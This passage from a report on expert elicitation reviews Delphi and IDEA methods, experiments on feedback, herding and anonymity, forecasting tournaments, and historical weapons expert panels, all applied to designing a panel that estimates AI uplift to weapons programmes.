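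### What a reason can do that a number can't

A reason can shift every estimate in the same direction, even beyond the range of the first answers. Suppose the production engineer points out that about half the months everyone has been counting should be excluded, because they fall in a period when the programme is waiting for material anyway. If the others accept this, all six experts halve their estimates. The new answers are 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 6 and 12, with a mean of 4.25. The expert who wrote 2 now writes 1, moving away from the group mean, which she would have had no reason to do if she had seen only the numbers.

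The range has again fallen from 22 to 11, exactly as it did when everyone moved halfway to the mean. Several very different second rounds produce the same convergence:

| What the experts do between rounds | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round answers | 8.5 | 5 | 22 |
| All move halfway to the group mean | 8.5 | 6.75 | 11 |
| All move halfway to the group median | 6.75 | 5 | 11 |
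| The other five move halfway to the expert who wrote 2 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 11 |
| The other five move halfway to the expert who wrote 24 | 16.25 | 14.5 | 11 |
| All halve their answers because of a new fact | 4.25 | 2.5 | 11 |

The final mean varies from 4.25 to 16.25, but someone who saw only the fall in the range would think the panel had made the same progress each time. The organisers also affect the result when they choose which statistic to feed back, because feeding back the mean shifts the median and vice versa.

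The outcomes in the two rows where everyone follows one person are more likely in an IDEA discussion than in a Delphi, where each expert has the same influence on the figure fed back to the others. Following one person isn't always bad, because she may be the one who knows. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, and concluded that whether concentrated influence helps a group depends partly on how its first estimates were distributed.

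Reasons can be wrong. If the engineer is mistaken about the material, six people now hold the same mistaken belief. But the other experts can check a reason against what they know, which they can't do with only the number 24. For example, someone who has seen a programme that never had to wait for material can object.

### How herding gets in

*A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons people go along with a crowd. They may think the others know more than they do, or they may feel uncomfortable differing from the group. Anonymity mainly protects against the second, and it also stops people from deferring to rank.

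A junior analyst can still be intimidated into deferring to the majority when five unnamed colleagues all say about 3 months. Rowe and Wright suspect that purely statistical feedback may encourage the very group pressure that Delphi was meant to prevent. Moving toward the majority can also be sensible. An expert on export controls who has never thought about production schedules should probably give her own first guess little weight. But if all six experts reason this way, each treats the others' guesses as better informed than they are.

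Anonymity also doesn't reduce anchoring, because the group median can act as an anchor no matter whose estimates produced it. Delphi panelists make their first estimates without seeing a median, but they are shown one before they revise their estimates in the second round.

Fatigue and the wish to finish both push experts toward agreement. By the fortieth question, copying the group's figure is easier than thinking again, and an expert who wants the exercise to end may guess that agreement will end it, especially if the organisers have said they will continue until answers settle. Classical Delphi makes this worse by asking for reasons only from experts whose answers fall outside the middle half, so an expert can avoid writing an explanation by moving their answer into that range. Asking everyone for reasons removes this incentive, and a fixed number of rounds removes the incentive to agree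 in order to finish sooner.

Some experts get tired and leave, which can also look like convergence. If the expert who wrote 24 drops out and the others keep their answers, the range falls from 22 to 10. Rowe and Wright say it is an open question whether the people who drop out are the worst panellists or only the busiest.

### Telling learning from herding

The most useful check is a control group that answers twice without any feedback. People sometimes improve just by thinking again, and without a control the organisers will credit the feedback for that improvement. In studies that Rowe and Wright reviewed, feedback often did no better than answering again without it, or did worse. A panel of six is too small to split, but the team could pick ten of 20 questions at random, show the group's answers for those ten only, and have everyone answer all 20 again. This works for written feedback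 but less well for a discussion, because an argument about one question changes how people think about the next.

A study with more people can give one group only the numbers and another only the reasons. If both groups move equally far in the same direction, the reasons probably aren't adding much. If the group that saw only numbers moves toward the median while the group that saw reasons moves somewhere else, the reasons have their own effect. Researchers need questions with known answers to tell whether that effect is an improvement.

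Known answers also let the organisers check whether the less accurate experts revised more. The fair comparison is between experts who started equally far from the median. Experts far from the median tend both to move more and to be further from the truth, so even a panel that only moves towards the median will seem to correct its worst members. If, among experts who started equally far away, those further from the truth moved more, something other than the median influenced them. Dalkey found both influences in his student panels, but the median's was much stronger. In Becker's first experiment more accurate people revised less, but in a later one on financial forecasts the group average didn't improve. It would be risky to assume that stubborn weapons experts are the accurate ones without testing them, and suitable test questions are scarce.

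On questions with no known answer, the team can at least ask each expert why she changed her estimate. "I had counted staff months instead of calendar months" and "I hadn't known about the wait for material" are signs of learning, but "Most people were lower" is not. These explanations are imperfect because someone who moved because of an anchor may not know it and will give a more respectable reason. The direction of a change is harder to fake. Someone who moves away from the group, or past its average to the other side, isn't simply closing in on it. Dalkey made a similar point about the median, which can't shift unless somebody crosses it (strictly, on a panel with an odd number of members). It also makes sense to ask the experts who didn't move for their reasons, because one who stays at 24 may know something or may have stopped reading the feedback.

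The ranges from the four-step question provide another check, because they should usually narrow much less than the spread of best guesses does. In the example where shared and private errors are each about 6 months, an expert who sees all six answers and adopts their mean cuts her typical error from 8.5 months to 6.5. That justifies narrowing her range by about a quarter, even if all the best guesses are now identical. A new fact about the programme could justify more narrowing, so the team should compare the change in her range with the reasons she recorded. If her range has halved and her only reason is that the others agree with her, she is treating their agreement as evidence against an error they may all share.

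## Laboratory experiments on feedback, anonymity and repeated rounds

Researchers can test whether people learn between rounds by asking them questions whose answers only the researchers know. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1960s, first with Delphi questionnaires and later with people connected by computer.

### RAND's almanac questions

In 1968, Dalkey and colleagues at RAND ran a series of experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, most of them students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They paid the students to answer questions such as "How many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965?", usually 20 per session, and to answer again after seeing the median and quartiles of the group's answers. Dalkey wanted questions that nobody could answer from memory but everybody knew something about, because he thought experts who are asked for an opinion are in a similar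 position.

Students' first answers to a question often differed by a factor of 10,000. In the second round their answers moved much closer together, and individual scores improved a great deal, largely because students with extreme answers moved toward the median. The group median also improved across 287 questions, but only slightly. Individual scores would have improved even if everyone had just moved toward the middle, so only the small gain in the median might reflect learning.

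Dalkey also compared Delphi with meetings. Two groups of five graduate students each answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. The discussions followed a strict procedure, in which the students listed everything they knew, worked out the answer in several ways and tried to reach a consensus. For the questionnaires, they sat in separate cubicles and answered over four rounds. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the meeting's consensus on 7. Tossing a coin for each question would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

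In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, answered again after seeing the median and quartiles, then talked in groups of two or three and answered a third time. The feedback made the overall median more accurate on 8 questions and less accurate on 4. The discussion made it more accurate on 9 and less accurate on 8.

Dalkey concluded from these and similar results that discussion makes group estimates worse more often than not. His own second experiment doesn't show that, since 9 against 8 is close to no effect. A study by Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices, supports him better. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 indices, and forecasts by students who chose their own methods were more accurate for 2. When Campbell's two Delphi groups then met to agree on a few of the forecasts, one group made three out of four worse and the other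 made four out of five worse. The groups that hadn't used Delphi improved most of theirs by talking, perhaps because their members still had information to share.

Dalkey's data also give a rough idea of how much error the students shared. The average error of the group median grew in proportion to the spread of the first answers, but was larger than it would have been if the students' errors were independent and centred on the truth. Averaging could not remove the excess. On individual questions, spread predicted error poorly, with a correlation of only 0.26. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found a significantly stronger relationship when eight groups of about 20 students and graduates made short-range predictions.

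A wide first-round spread may therefore be a useful warning, although Cooke's professional panels did no better when their members agreed. The spread in a later round is harder to interpret because feedback has already narrowed it.

### Counting the studies

In Rowe and Wright's count of experiments, Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. If each study were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would come up about once in 77 tries, but one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would come up more than once in five. The evidence that Delphi beats meetings is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it beats a simple average.

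A count like this doesn't show how large the advantage is, and it gives a small study of students the same weight as a large one of professionals. Delphi participants also think about each question at least twice, while the people whose answers form the simple average usually think about it once, so some of Delphi's advantage over the average may come from thinking again.

Sackman had been much harsher in 1974, calling conventional Delphi unreliable and unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice". His RAND report judged it against professional standards for opinion questionnaires and scientific standards for experiments. *Delphi Critique*, the book version, draws on about 150 Delphi studies, but Sackman acknowledged that his inferences rested on illustrative examples. The 12-to-2 count is evidence against part of his criticism, but it does not resolve his complaint about standards.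 *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied an earlier review by Rowe and Wright, similarly notes that there are few validation studies and that they often leave out relevant conditions.

### Seeing other people's answers in Zurich

Most Delphi experiments vary several things at once. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reduced the exchange between participants to little more than numerical estimates. The experiment divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12, with each student alone in a cubicle. They answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy, and gave five successive answers to each.

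For two questions, the students saw only their own previous answer. For two others they also saw the mean of the group's answers, and for the last two they saw all 12 answers, with a graph of how each person's had changed. The researchers rotated the questions so that each one appeared under all three conditions. They paid for every answer within 40% of the truth, and paid more for closer ones, so students earned nothing for agreeing with each other.

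The answers converged strongly when students could see what others had written and hardly at all when they couldn't, but the group's error changed only slightly in either case. The convergence occurred without anyone arguing, invoking their status or learning who else was in the group.

Lorenz and colleagues were also concerned that such a group could mislead someone who relies on its advice. They ranked each group's 12 answers and counted how many answers in from the nearer end the truth lay. The count is 6 if the truth lies between the two middle answers and 0 if it lies outside all of them. It was about one point lower when students saw other people's answers. A government that treated the range of final answers as the range of reasonable possibilities would therefore be more likely to miss the truth after feedback than before. Students who saw other answers also became more confident,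 compared with those who saw none, although the group had become no more accurate.

An uplift panel could have the same problem. If its report gives only the final estimates, their agreement will look like certainty. The first-round estimates better show how much the experts disagreed when thinking independently, so it would make sense to publish both sets.

The group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean, but probably not because they learned anything. On the border question, the true length is 734 kilometres. The median of the first answers was 300 and the geometric mean was 338, but a few very high guesses raised the ordinary mean to 1,959. Lorenz and colleagues scored the groups by the geometric mean, which was below the truth on all six questions, while the ordinary mean was above it on all six. Seeing the ordinary mean led most students to raise their answers,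 which happened to bring the geometric mean closer to the truth. The researchers point this out and say the effect may differ with other questions.

### Networks of forty

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Each participant gave three answers and could win money if the final one was accurate.

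The researchers placed 1,040 of these people in networks of 40. Between answers, each person saw the average answer of the people directly connected to them. In the 13 decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of connections. In each of the 13 centralised networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. The other 320 people were a control group and answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers.

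In a doctoral dissertation that includes the experiment, Becker reports that the spread of answers in the decentralised networks fell by 43% and the average individual's error by 23%. The error of the group median fell by only 12%, and that of the group mean by 10%. Among the people who did not see other people's answers, the spread and the average individual error each fell by 3%, and neither the group mean nor the median changed significantly. The improvement in the networks must therefore have come mostly from the feedback.

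The error of the group mean fell only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers. On the invented uplift panel, the first answers (2, 3, 4, 6, 12 and 24 months) have a standard deviation of about 7.7 months. If the result carried over, the typical error of the panel's mean would fall from about 5.3 months to about 4.7, while the experts' answers would be almost twice as close together.

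The mean improved because people who were further from the truth revised more. This held even after the researchers adjusted for how far each person had started from the neighbours' average. In the decentralised networks, groups in which this tendency was stronger also improved more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Nobody told participants who was accurate, so those with better estimates apparently had some sense that they were better and gave more weight to their own answers.

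The centralised networks converged just as much, with the spread falling by 42%, so an organiser who measured only convergence could not tell the two kinds of network apart. But on average, neither the mean nor the median improved reliably in the centralised networks. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first answer was on the same side of the group mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side.

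### Why the two experiments seem to clash

| | Zurich groups that saw others' answers | Decentralised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 12 | 40 |
| Revisions after the first answer | 4 | 2 |
| Spread of answers | Fell strongly | Fell by 43% |
| Average individual error | Fell | Fell by 23% |
| Error of the group's answer | Fell slightly, without a clear effect | Fell by 10% (mean) or 12% (median) |

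The findings are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Part of the dispute is about whose accuracy matters. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that holds for any set of answers:

squared error of the mean + variance of the answers = average squared error of the individuals

If the truth is 6 months, the terms for the invented panel are 6.3, 58.6 and 64.8 after rounding. When feedback reduces the variance without changing the error of the mean, individuals must become more accurate on average. Becker reports that Farrell confirmed this by reanalyzing the Zurich data. Greater individual accuracy helps a doctor or investor who will act on her own estimate.

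Network structure explains why Becker's two kinds of network behaved differently, but not why Becker's results differed from Zurich's. When all 12 Zurich students saw the mean of all 12 answers, everyone had an equal place in the network, as in Becker's decentralised condition. Differences in who revised most don't seem to explain it either. Another reanalysis that Becker cites, by Madirolas and de Polavieja, found that in Zurich, too, the more accurate students revised less.

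Becker thinks the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size, and simulations based on the Zurich data support this. That seems plausible, since the error did fall slightly. If so, the benefit was modest and about the same size in both experiments.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* offers another part of the explanation, with a mathematical model that reproduces the Zurich findings. In the model, a group's initial diversity and accuracy determine whether social influence helps, so there is no general answer to whether it is good for groups.

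Almaatouq and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 687 group estimates from 99 groups, drawn from four earlier experiments that included both of these. For each question, they checked whether the first answers better fitted a symmetrical bell curve or a skewed curve, with most answers low and a few very high. Groups in which everyone had similar influence made smaller errors when the bell curve fitted better, while groups dominated by a few people made smaller errors when the skewed curve did.

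This second result occurs because a few enormous guesses can badly distort the mean of a skewed set of answers. Someone picked at random to lead the group is unlikely to have made one of those guesses, so the leader's influence pulls the group back toward ordinary values. Estimates of months saved may well be skewed, as the invented panel's are. But such a panel doesn't need a dominant member, because real panels don't pick their dominant members at random, and an organiser can limit the damage from extreme guesses more safely by using the median.

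### Numbers alone or numbers with reasons

The participants in Zurich and in Becker's networks saw only numbers, so these experiments can't show what effect seeing other people's reasons has. Rowe and Wright tested this by asking people to forecast economic and political events, then giving them either no feedback, averages, or other people's reasons without the averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be toward the truth, and their accuracy improved the most.

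This is the pattern learning should produce. The more useful feedback led to fewer revisions, so organisers who judge a round by how many experts revised their answers could be misled.

Experiments with discussion have had mixed results. In a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, which Becker describes, written feedback gave no improvement over independent estimates, but talking gave a significant one. However, the groups were very small and the independent participants answered only once, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. Becker also cites a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, in which small groups that deliberated produced better estimates than large groups of independent people. Participants later reported that sharing arguments was an important part of the discussion. The study did not compare discussion with an exchange of numerical estimates.

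These results conflict with Dalkey's low opinion of meetings. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile them. An unstructured discussion resembles a centralised network, because talkative or persuasive people gain influence, while Delphi is closer to a decentralised one. The better method would then depend partly on how the first answers are distributed. This would explain some of the conflict, but it treats discussion only as a way of distributing influence. An argument can also give people a fact they didn't have, and few of these experiments were designed to separate the effect of new information from that of influence.

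### Anonymous or named answers

The best-known evidence for anonymity comes from studies of conformity. In the 1950s Solomon Asch found that people would give an obviously false answer after everyone else in the room had given it. Becker describes a follow-up in which Deutsch and Gerard (1955) repeated the experiment with some participants in view of each other and others exchanging answers anonymously. Anonymity reduced conformity significantly but did not eliminate it.

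People can move strongly toward a group even without social pressure. The students in Zurich converged even though they had no reason to fear anyone's disapproval and earned money only for being right.

Measures of conformity don't show whether a panel is accurate, however, and names can carry useful information. If the only panellist who has run a production line disagrees with the others about production, they should probably listen to her, but a codename hides her experience from them. Confidence is a poor substitute for that information. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, a review of research in social psychology, argue that panellists may treat confidence as a sign of status when it is not a valid sign of expertise. They also think some pressure toward consensus remains in Delphi despite the anonymity.

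Comparisons between Delphi panels and meetings can't show whether anonymity caused a difference in accuracy, because the two differ in who is visible, how people communicate and whether they answer privately at the end. A cleaner test would give two sets of panels the same questions and reasons, and attach names to the answers in only one set.

### The second round and later ones

Experts on a panel first learn what the others think in the second round, so that round can add the most. The value of a third round depends on what the organisers send out before it. Averages alone only update a number the experts have already seen, whereas reasons let them reply to arguments that first appeared in the second round.

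In Becker's decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell after each of the two revisions, by 43% in total. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, four revisions would remove about two-thirds of the original spread, even if nobody learned anything. In the few experiments with many rounds that Rowe and Wright describe, accuracy stops improving by about the third or fourth round. An organiser who continues until the answers settle may therefore be increasing agreement long after accuracy has stopped improving.

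Repeated rounds also made the students in Zurich more confident, without a matching gain in the group's accuracy. They rated their confidence only after the first and fifth answers, so the experiment can't show when it rose. For a panel on weapons uplift, a sensible default seems to be one revision after panelists exchange reasons, and another only if the last round produced new arguments.

### Students, trivia and no secrets

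Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and they answered questions about telephones, borders and jars of candies. Dalkey thought this mattered less than it might seem, because experiments on economic and technological predictions had shown similar patterns of spread and convergence, though he wanted more controlled studies to confirm this. He and Brown later found that spread is more closely related to accuracy for predictions than for almanac questions, so at least some results depend on the type of question.

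Lorenz and colleagues found that the harmful effects of seeing other people's answers were weaker for easier questions and for people more confident in their answers. They avoided questions about which the students would have no clue. An expert guessing how an AI system would change the schedule of a secret programme may have less to go on than a Zurich student guessing the length of the Swiss border. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, which deals with people who repeatedly share opinions about objective facts, advises caution in using such methods for important group decisions.

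The mechanism behind Becker's improvement may also be unreliable, since the group average didn't improve in the later experiment on financial forecasts. The mechanism depends on accurate people having some sense that they are accurate. Most people have estimated quantities and percentages before and have sometimes learned how close they were. Weapons experts have had no such feedback on their estimates of AI uplift.

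Some of the differences favour real panels. Everyone who looked at the same photograph had the same evidence, and Dalkey allowed no outside information into his sessions. A weapons designer, a production engineer and an intelligence analyst know different things, so they have more to gain from exchanging reasons than a group of students does, but only if they can tell each other what they know. None of the participants in these experiments had to withhold the reason for an answer because it was classified, and the researchers could check all of their answers.

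## Tests of IDEA on questions whose answers became known

Since 2010, researchers have tested IDEA on real forecasts and estimates, later comparing the answers with what happened. Unlike the students in Zurich, participants in these tests could look things up and give each other reasons as well as numbers.

### An intelligence forecasting tournament

In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, announced a four-year forecasting tournament. Five university teams competed to predict political, economic and military events. Each had to beat the simple average of a pool of analysts' forecasts. One team collected some of its forecasts from groups that used an early form of IDEA. *The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, 2012) describes the first year.

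The team ran four groups in Australia and three in the United States, with 6 to 10 people in each. Anyone with an interest in world affairs could join. Each group answered three to five yes-or-no questions a month, such as whether Australia would formally transfer uranium to India by 1 June 2012. Participants gave their highest, lowest and best estimates of each probability, discussed their answers by email, and then answered again in private. They didn't have to stay anonymous and could tell each other about their backgrounds.

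The tournament used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome and adds the results. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.98. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong outcome scores 2, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5 whether or not the event happens.

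Over the year, the American groups' scores were 10% better than the baseline and the Australian groups' were 51% better. The team's prediction market, where people trade on outcomes, beat the baseline by 47%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the Australian groups may have done better because they were more diverse, but they didn't test this. The Australians also answered different questions, which may have been easier, although the organisers had matched them to the official ones for timing, structure and context.

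Among people who revised their forecasts, Brier scores were 23% better in the second round than in the first. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the Brier score squares errors, so moving from 70% to 74% on an event that then happens improves the score by about 25%. The 23% also leaves out everyone who kept their first answer. If two-thirds of forecasts stayed the same and were initially as accurate as the others, the improvement across all forecasts would be only about 8%. Some of the improvement may also have come from the second round being later, since forecasting generally gets easier as the deadline approaches.

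The groups' averages were very similar, even on questions they got wrong. Wintle and colleagues think the groups may have found the same information. If so, a second panel would probably have given the same wrong answers and so would not have revealed the error.

### Four years of forecasts

In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (2017), Hanea, McBride and colleagues reported that IDEA did well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market. They cautioned that some results weren't statistically significant and that the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

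*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, covers all four years, with 150 people and 155 questions. Most people who changed their forecasts moved toward what eventually happened. Forecasters' answers were about as correlated after the discussion as before, which counts against herding, because copying should make answers more alike. People who commented more, or who shared and read more links, also scored better, though they may have been better forecasters to begin with.

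Forecasters also gave narrower ranges after the discussion. Those who participated more actively didn't have significantly narrower ranges than others, so Hanea and colleagues speculate that the extra confidence came from seeing other people's ranges rather than from the discussion. The students in Zurich also became more confident when they could see other people's answers.

The tournament offers little support for Becker's idea that accurate people have some sense of their own accuracy. Among the 53 people who answered at least 20 questions, those with narrower ranges weren't significantly more accurate. But *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), a later study that used IDEA, cites some evidence that confidence in a single judgement can be a sign that the judgement is accurate, even though confident people are no more accurate on average.

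From the third year on, the team put the previous year's best forecasters in a separate group without telling them. These groups did better than the others, but not by a statistically significant margin. In the one year with enough data to try them, Cooke's weights improved the results slightly further, but this gain was not significant either. The team had calculated the weights from the same forecasts it used to test them, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

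The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, singled out its best forecasters on a much larger scale. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports evidence that this helped, and that training people in probability and letting them work in teams did too. The teams shared information and discussed their reasons, but they didn't get formal feedback on everyone's first answers, as IDEA groups do.

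### Starfish, river water and coral

The starfish estimate that fell from 10.16 to 0.32 comes from a larger test about the Great Barrier Reef. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef 14 questions about the coming months, on topics such as water temperature, river discharge and coral trout catches. They randomly assigned the participants to eight groups and ran the panels by email over five weeks. They could score only 13 questions because the method of counting stranded turtles changed during the study.

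Eighteen people dropped out after the first round, mostly because they had too much other work. Their first-round answers had been as good as those of the people who stayed.

The researchers measured the quality of the ranges in two ways. The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the truth. If people are 80% confident in their ranges, it should be 0.80. Informativeness is the width of a range divided by the span of everyone's ranges on that question, so a lower figure is better. On the invented uplift panel, the production engineer's range was 0 to 18 months. If the panel's ranges together spanned 0 to 60 months, she would score 18/60, or 0.3. The two measures should be read together, as with the two scores in Cooke's method.

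For best guesses, they used an error score based on logarithms, which runs from 0 (perfect) to about 0.31.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Error score, median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error score, median group | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Error score, all 58 people averaged | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Hit rate, median group (target 0.80) | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hit rate, all 58 people averaged | 0.69 | 0.69 |
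| Informativeness, median group | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Of the 58 people who stayed, 44 changed at least one best guess. Of those 44, 36 became more accurate overall and 8 (18%) became less accurate. The typical gain was about twice the typical loss. Of the 45 people who changed their ranges, 25 became better calibrated, 8 became worse calibrated and 12 did not change in calibration. The groups' hit rate rose from 0.69 to 0.77, or one more correct range out of 13, and their ranges did not widen.

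The groups' best guesses improved less clearly than the individuals'. Six of the eight groups became more accurate, but tossing a coin for each group would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. When individuals changed their best guesses, they typically moved closer to the truth 67% of the time, compared with 52% for changes in group averages.

The average of all 58 people's answers hardly improved after discussion. Averaging that many answers in the first round had probably removed most of the errors that differed from person to person, leaving mainly the errors people shared. If so, discussion did little to correct the shared errors. An organiser might get some of the benefit of a second round by recruiting more people, although Hemming and colleagues found that the 58 together did no better than an average group of five to nine.

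Much of the improvement seems to have come from correcting mistakes. On the starfish question, one participant changed an answer of 60 to 0.6, and another had been wrong about which town the reef was near. Two questions were ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them, and the facilitator clarified them between rounds. The less accurate people didn't revise by larger amounts than the others, so Becker's mechanism doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

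News may also have contributed to the improvement. Media reports of coral bleaching spread between the two rounds, and estimates on the bleaching question generally rose. Both teams acknowledge that neither the reef study nor the tournament had a control group that answered twice without feedback. Without one, there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion rather than the news, the clarified questions or thinking again.

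### Predicting which findings replicate

The repliCATS project used IDEA to judge whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five people with relevant expertise assessed 25 research claims. They estimated the probability that a replication would find a statistically significant result, and each claim had at least one replication to check the estimates against. The researchers also studied the reasons behind the estimates.

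This task resembles an uplift question more than counting starfish does, because the experts had to judge the strength of an argument and its evidence rather than extend a series of measurements. But 25 claims are too few to distinguish methods that differ moderately in accuracy. If one group classified 20 claims correctly and another classified 16, the difference could be due to chance. Using five groups helps only partly, because a claim that misleads one group may well mislead the others.

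### Eminent experts

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether respected experts give better estimates. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people from fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. Participants introduced themselves briefly, then rated how well they and each of the others would do on factual questions about their subject. They then answered five to ten questions using the four-step format, discussed the results and answered again.

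The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most people had just met. More experienced people also tended to get higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. High-status people did not do significantly better or worse than the others in any of the workshops, before or after discussion.

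Workshops of 13 to 25 people are too small to detect a weak relationship, though. Pooling the six results gives a correlation of about 0.19 between higher status and greater accuracy in both rounds, just short of statistical significance. Even if that figure is right, status would account for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

In most workshops, the group average was at least about as accurate as the answers of the most highly regarded person. This comparison favours the group, because Burgman and colleagues used the group's average from after discussion but the individual's answers from before it. They also found that average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. In one workshop, several of the most experienced participants improved substantially once they had clarified the questions and considered other opinions. They may have had useful knowledge from the start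 but been unable to apply it until they understood the questions.

In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts. Yet in the first round, women's ranges contained the correct answer 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's, partly because the women gave wider ranges. Women's best guesses were also slightly more accurate. Hemming and colleagues compared many characteristics and had not expected this difference, so the result needs confirming before anyone uses it to select a panel.

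These results are a reason for an uplift panel not to give the former head of a laboratory extra weight because of his rank. They don't show that panel members need no expertise, because most people in Burgman's workshops had relevant training. The workshop questions also had answers in databases or unpublished results, whereas a senior person in a secret programme may have seen records that nobody else on the panel has. Organisers should therefore choose people for what they have had the chance to learn, and look for members whose information comes from different places.

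### From reefs and elections to weapons programmes

Of IDEA's benefits, clearing up misunderstandings of the question probably carries over best to uplift panels, because it works even if nobody knows the true answer. It may help more there than in the reef study, because uplift experts can misread the baseline and the type of actor as well as the unit.

Averaging should also help, since the reef groups were more accurate than the median individual before any discussion, but it would not remove errors that the panelists share.

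Sharing evidence is harder when there are no past measurements. One reef participant noted that surveys in 2015 had found 0.05 starfish per tow of a diver behind a boat, and argued that the number would rise by no more than ten times. The true figure was 0.14. Nobody can use past figures to rule out AI saving a weapons programme 24 months, because there is no public record of how much time it has saved earlier programmes. Hemming and colleagues question how well experts would do if conditions differed greatly from past data, and a powerful new AI system could cause such a change.

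Past frequencies can also make political forecasting easier than it looks. If one in ten events of a given kind occurs, a person who answers 10% every time will get an average Brier score of 0.18 without knowing anything about the individual cases. An uplift panel has no comparable frequency to use. It also can't assume its 80% ranges would contain the truth about as often as the reef groups' did, because those groups estimated quantities that people had measured for years.

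The answers to most of the tournament's questions became known within 12 months. A second round can help even when the answers aren't known, since the reef participants improved before they learned any of the answers. But organisers need known answers to identify the best forecasters or give them more weight. Hanea and Hemming say that calibrating experts on probabilities takes hundreds of similar questions, far more than the 20 to 30 that a panel can reasonably answer.

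The tournament and reef participants were also free to explain their reasoning. Hanea and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their findings hold where people seek status or guard information, and former weapons officials may do both. If the expert who answered 24 can't explain why, the others learn only her number. Their second round would then be much like the experiment in Zurich, and might increase agreement with hardly any gain in accuracy.

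## Expert panels on nuclear and biological weapons before AI

Long before AI became a concern, organisers asked experts about untestable weapons and unprecedented attacks. RAND questioned seven experts repeatedly in 1951. A US senator questioned 85 experts once, in late 2004 and early 2005. In 2015, researchers published a Delphi study of 59 experts on biological weapons.

### Seven experts at RAND

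RAND's panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, they had to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time.

RAND finished its report in November 1951, but the public account, Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, did not appear until 1963. It describes a series of questionnaires "in depth", with controlled feedback between them. Its catalogue entry calls the public version an "abridgement and revision" of the original, so people who learned the method from it were relying on an edited account.

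heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that one expert estimated 167 bombs and another 367, although its headline puts the top figure at 360. With either figure, the higher estimate is only about 2.2 times the lower one. That is remarkably close for a question with no precedent. But answers nearly always converge in a Delphi exercise, so an organiser would expect a narrow gap whether or not the experts had learned anything.

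The estimates could have been close to one another without being accurate, because four of the seven experts came from the same profession and the organisers supplied the panel with data. If those data exaggerated how quickly factories recover from bombing, for example, all seven estimates could have been too high.

Dalkey and Helmer wrote in 1963 that the purpose of the Delphi method was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group, though Dalkey later expected a spread of opinion in the final round. FactorDaily describes a moderator who repeats the exercise until satisfied that the group has reached some sort of consensus. Under that rule, every panel that finishes will have agreed, whether or not it is right.

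Experts can also agree on a total while disagreeing about the estimates behind it. Suppose one expert thinks an attacker would have to hit 100 factories with two bombs each, while another thinks 40 factories with five bombs each would be enough. Both answer 200 bombs, and if the organisers feed back only the totals, neither expert will discover that they disagree. Asking about the steps in each expert's reasoning can reveal the disagreement and identify the parts that someone could check. An economist could look up how concentrated munitions production was in 1951, even though nobody could observe how the country would cope with losing that production.

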